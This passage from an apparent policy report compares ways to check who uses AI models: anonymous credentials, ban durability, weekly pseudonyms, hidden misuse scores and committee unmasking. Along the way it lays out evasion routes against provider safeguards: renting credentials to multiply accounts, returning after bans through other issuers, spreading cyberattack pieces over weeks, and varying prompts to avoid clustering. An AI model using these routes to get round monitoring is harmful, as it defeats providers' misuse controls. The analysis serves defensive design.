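A credential could go out of date the day after it is issued. Suppose Chinese companies own 48% of a firm in London, and one of them buys another 3%. The firm is now excluded, but a credential issued for a year would still show it as eligible. A credential that lasted a week would be safer, but someone would have to pay for 52 checks a year.

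An employee could also get around the ownership rule with a personal credential. A British engineer at the London firm could truthfully prove that she is British and over 18, then use her own account for the firm's work. The provider could detect this only by looking at what she was doing.

### Lent credentials and returning users

A customer who proves eligibility without a name can lend or sell the proof. Porcelli calculates how far this can go. If a website accepts several issuers, and issuer i gives each person kᵢ tokens per period, one person can appear as at most

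N = k₁ + k₂ + …

visitors in that period. An AI provider could use the same rule for accounts. If it accepted a government wallet that allowed two accounts and a passport service that allowed one, each person could have three. A reseller who rented credentials from 100 people could open 300.

The provider could then limit each account to, say, 200 requests a day. One person's credentials would cover 3 × 200 × 30 = 18,000 requests a month. A firm that wanted to make 151 million exchanges in a month, the number in Anthropic's September accusation against Alibaba, would need credentials from about 8,400 people. It could still recruit that many people, but it could no longer use just 5,000 accounts that made 30,000 exchanges each. The limits would also frustrate honest programmers whose AI agents make thousands of requests a day.

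The same rule applies to bans. When a provider bans someone's pseudonym, the person can't get a new one from the same credential. If the provider accepts credentials from several issuers, the person can return once with each other credential they're allowed. Adler and colleagues still favour several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over people's access to the internet. They want enough issuers to give people a choice but few enough to keep the number of credentials small.

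Today's EU wallets don't enforce the limit. Porcelli points out that the current design lets a user hold several pseudonyms at one website, delete them and create more. A banned person could therefore come back within minutes. Later versions may tie each person to a fixed number of pseudonyms, but countries can't yet offer this.

A passport proof has a similar gap. If the pseudonym depends on the passport's number or signature, renewing the passport produces a new pseudonym that isn't banned.

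Durable bans also make mistakes more serious. Someone wrongly banned today can open another account, but with a strict credential they might lose access to a leading model for years. They could appeal without giving a name by proving that the banned pseudonym is theirs.

OpenAI's plan to make approved resellers share bans also conflicts with anonymity. If each reseller sees a different pseudonym for the same person, it can't recognise someone another reseller has banned. OpenAI could tell all resellers to calculate the pseudonym from the same word, such as "OpenAI". Bans would then carry over, but resellers could also compare records and track law-abiding customers across services.

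### Misuse visible only across many requests

Unlinkable proofs of eligibility, like unlinkable payment credits, would keep a provider from seeing that twenty innocent-looking requests, each for one piece of a cyberattack, came from one person. If every request carries the same pseudonym, the provider can link them, but it can also build up a history that may reveal the person's name.

The provider could compromise by changing everyone's pseudonym each week. Each pseudonym would be a hash of the week's number, the secret and the provider's name. The provider could then link twenty requests a user sent between Monday and Friday, but not two sent a month apart. A patient attacker could therefore keep the provider from linking all their requests by spreading them over several weeks.

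OONI, a project whose volunteers measure internet censorship, has designed a credential that keeps a hidden count. Each time a volunteer submits a measurement, the software proves that

new count = old count + 1

and gets an updated credential. The volunteer can later prove that the count is above 1,000 without revealing the exact number.

OONI uses the count to judge how experienced a contributor is, but an AI provider could use a similar count to track misuse. Whenever its safety software marked a request as suspicious, the provider would add a point to the customer's hidden score. To continue, the customer would have to prove that the score was below ten. The provider could stop a persistent abuser without linking their requests, as long as old copies of the credential stopped working.

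The hidden score helps only if the safety software finds something suspicious in the individual requests. Twenty innocent-looking requests would add no points. A provider can also search all its traffic for similar prompts, whether or not it knows who sent them. Qian describes how Anthropic's Clio system found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam because their prompts had the same structure. Someone who made each request look different would be much harder to find.

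### Unmasking one abuser

Some designers want a way to identify a customer after serious misuse while everyone else stays anonymous. *Privacy Pass is Anamorphic* (Kutyłowski and Sobolewski, 2026) shows how to add this ability to Privacy Pass, a widely used system of anonymous tokens, without changing its visible messages. One version uses the same kind of blind signature as ecash.

In the earlier ecash example, a wallet disguised token number 5 with a random factor of 2, and the issuer saw 7. When the token comes back, the issuer can calculate which factor would connect it to each past withdrawal. That factor is 2 for the withdrawal where the issuer saw 7, and 17 for another customer's withdrawal where it saw 13. If wallets pick their factors at random, the issuer can't tell which one was actually used.

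But a wallet could put an encrypted message in the factor instead, perhaps containing the customer's account number. Only the true withdrawal then gives a factor with a readable message, so whoever has the decryption key can identify the customer. The message and its checks would fit, because they need only around half of a real factor's length of about 2,048 bits.

Kutyłowski and Sobolewski suggest splitting the key among a committee, which might include the issuer and a non-profit organisation. After a crime, the issuer would give the committee the offending token and its records of issuing tokens. The members could read that customer's message only if enough of them agreed, and they would never need to assemble the whole key.

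This power conflicts with personhood credentials as Adler and colleagues define them, because holders must remain untraceable even if the issuer and the service work together. Adler and colleagues also want the system to protect users if a government forces a service to hand over its records.

Anyone who controls the software or chip that runs the wallet could also turn on these hidden messages without telling the user. Kutyłowski and Sobolewski prove that an auditor couldn't detect this, even with all the issuer's private keys.

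For tokens that anyone can verify, users could protect themselves with a second program that mixes in another random factor and destroys the message. The phone can block this program by signing the messages that the phone sends to the issuer. No such program is possible for the other two kinds of token that Kutyłowski and Sobolewski studied.

Measures against selling tokens increase the danger. To stop people from copying tokens to a stranger's device, a designer may lock the cryptography inside a secure chip, but then the customer can't inspect the code that chooses the random factors.

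A government that wanted the power to unmask users could at least create it openly, through a law that named the committee's members, required a court order for each case and made the committee publish how many people it had unmasked. These rules wouldn't protect users from a government that could pressure every member, so some members would need to be in other countries. Amores-Sesar and colleagues' idea of a trace that expires would also limit the damage.

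Even an honest committee would identify only the person who obtained the credential. If an attacker had rented it from somebody in Nairobi for $30, the police would get the name of the person in Nairobi.

### Four policies compared

| Policy | What it stops | What it costs | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for everyone | Most casual returns after a ban; free-credit farming | A check for every user; loss of people without accepted documents | Every user's name, next to their prompts |
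| Identity checks only for dangerous capabilities | Casual and untraceable use of those capabilities | Delays for researchers and security staff | The names of a much smaller group |
| Anonymous proof of eligibility | Ineligible users without a borrowed credential; mass accounts, if issuers enforce limits | New systems that most people don't have yet | One fact and a pseudonym |
| Content monitoring without checks | Requests that look dangerous by themselves | Mistaken refusals; little power to ban anyone | The text of every prompt |

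Checking every user's identity would have made the June order easiest to obey, and it gives investigators the most information. It also collects far more data than most restrictions require. If a provider has 100 million users and 1% want advanced hacking tools, checking only that 1% creates a million identity records. Checking everyone creates 100 million, mostly for people who would be asking for help with essays, recipes and code.

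Checking users only when they want access to dangerous capabilities works only if the provider can keep those capabilities out of the public model. The jailbreak that led to the June order reportedly bypassed that separation, so a provider following this policy also has to monitor the unchecked users. The checks are easier to justify here than anywhere else, because one person with these capabilities could do serious harm, and security professionals are used to proving who they are.

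Anonymous proof would suit age limits and citizenship rules best. It can't establish location, and it does little to show who owns a company or to stop someone from using a borrowed credential. In December 2026, a provider that required it would exclude most of its customers, since few people have a suitable wallet. The provider could instead offer it as an alternative to uploading a passport, which would improve privacy without excluding anyone.

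Content monitoring catches some misuse by people who would pass any identity check, such as an American criminal with a valid passport. Skipping the identity check doesn't make the service private, though, because the provider still reads the prompts. Monitoring also can't enforce a rule about who the user is, because a request to fix a spreadsheet looks the same whether it comes from Shanghai or Ohio.

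A provider can set different policies for different services. It could let adults chat after an anonymous age check, ask for a passport before it unlocks hacking tools, and monitor the use of both. Under export or sanctions law, it might still need the names of customers who would otherwise qualify for anonymous access, unless regulators agreed to accept proof of eligibility that doesn't include a name.
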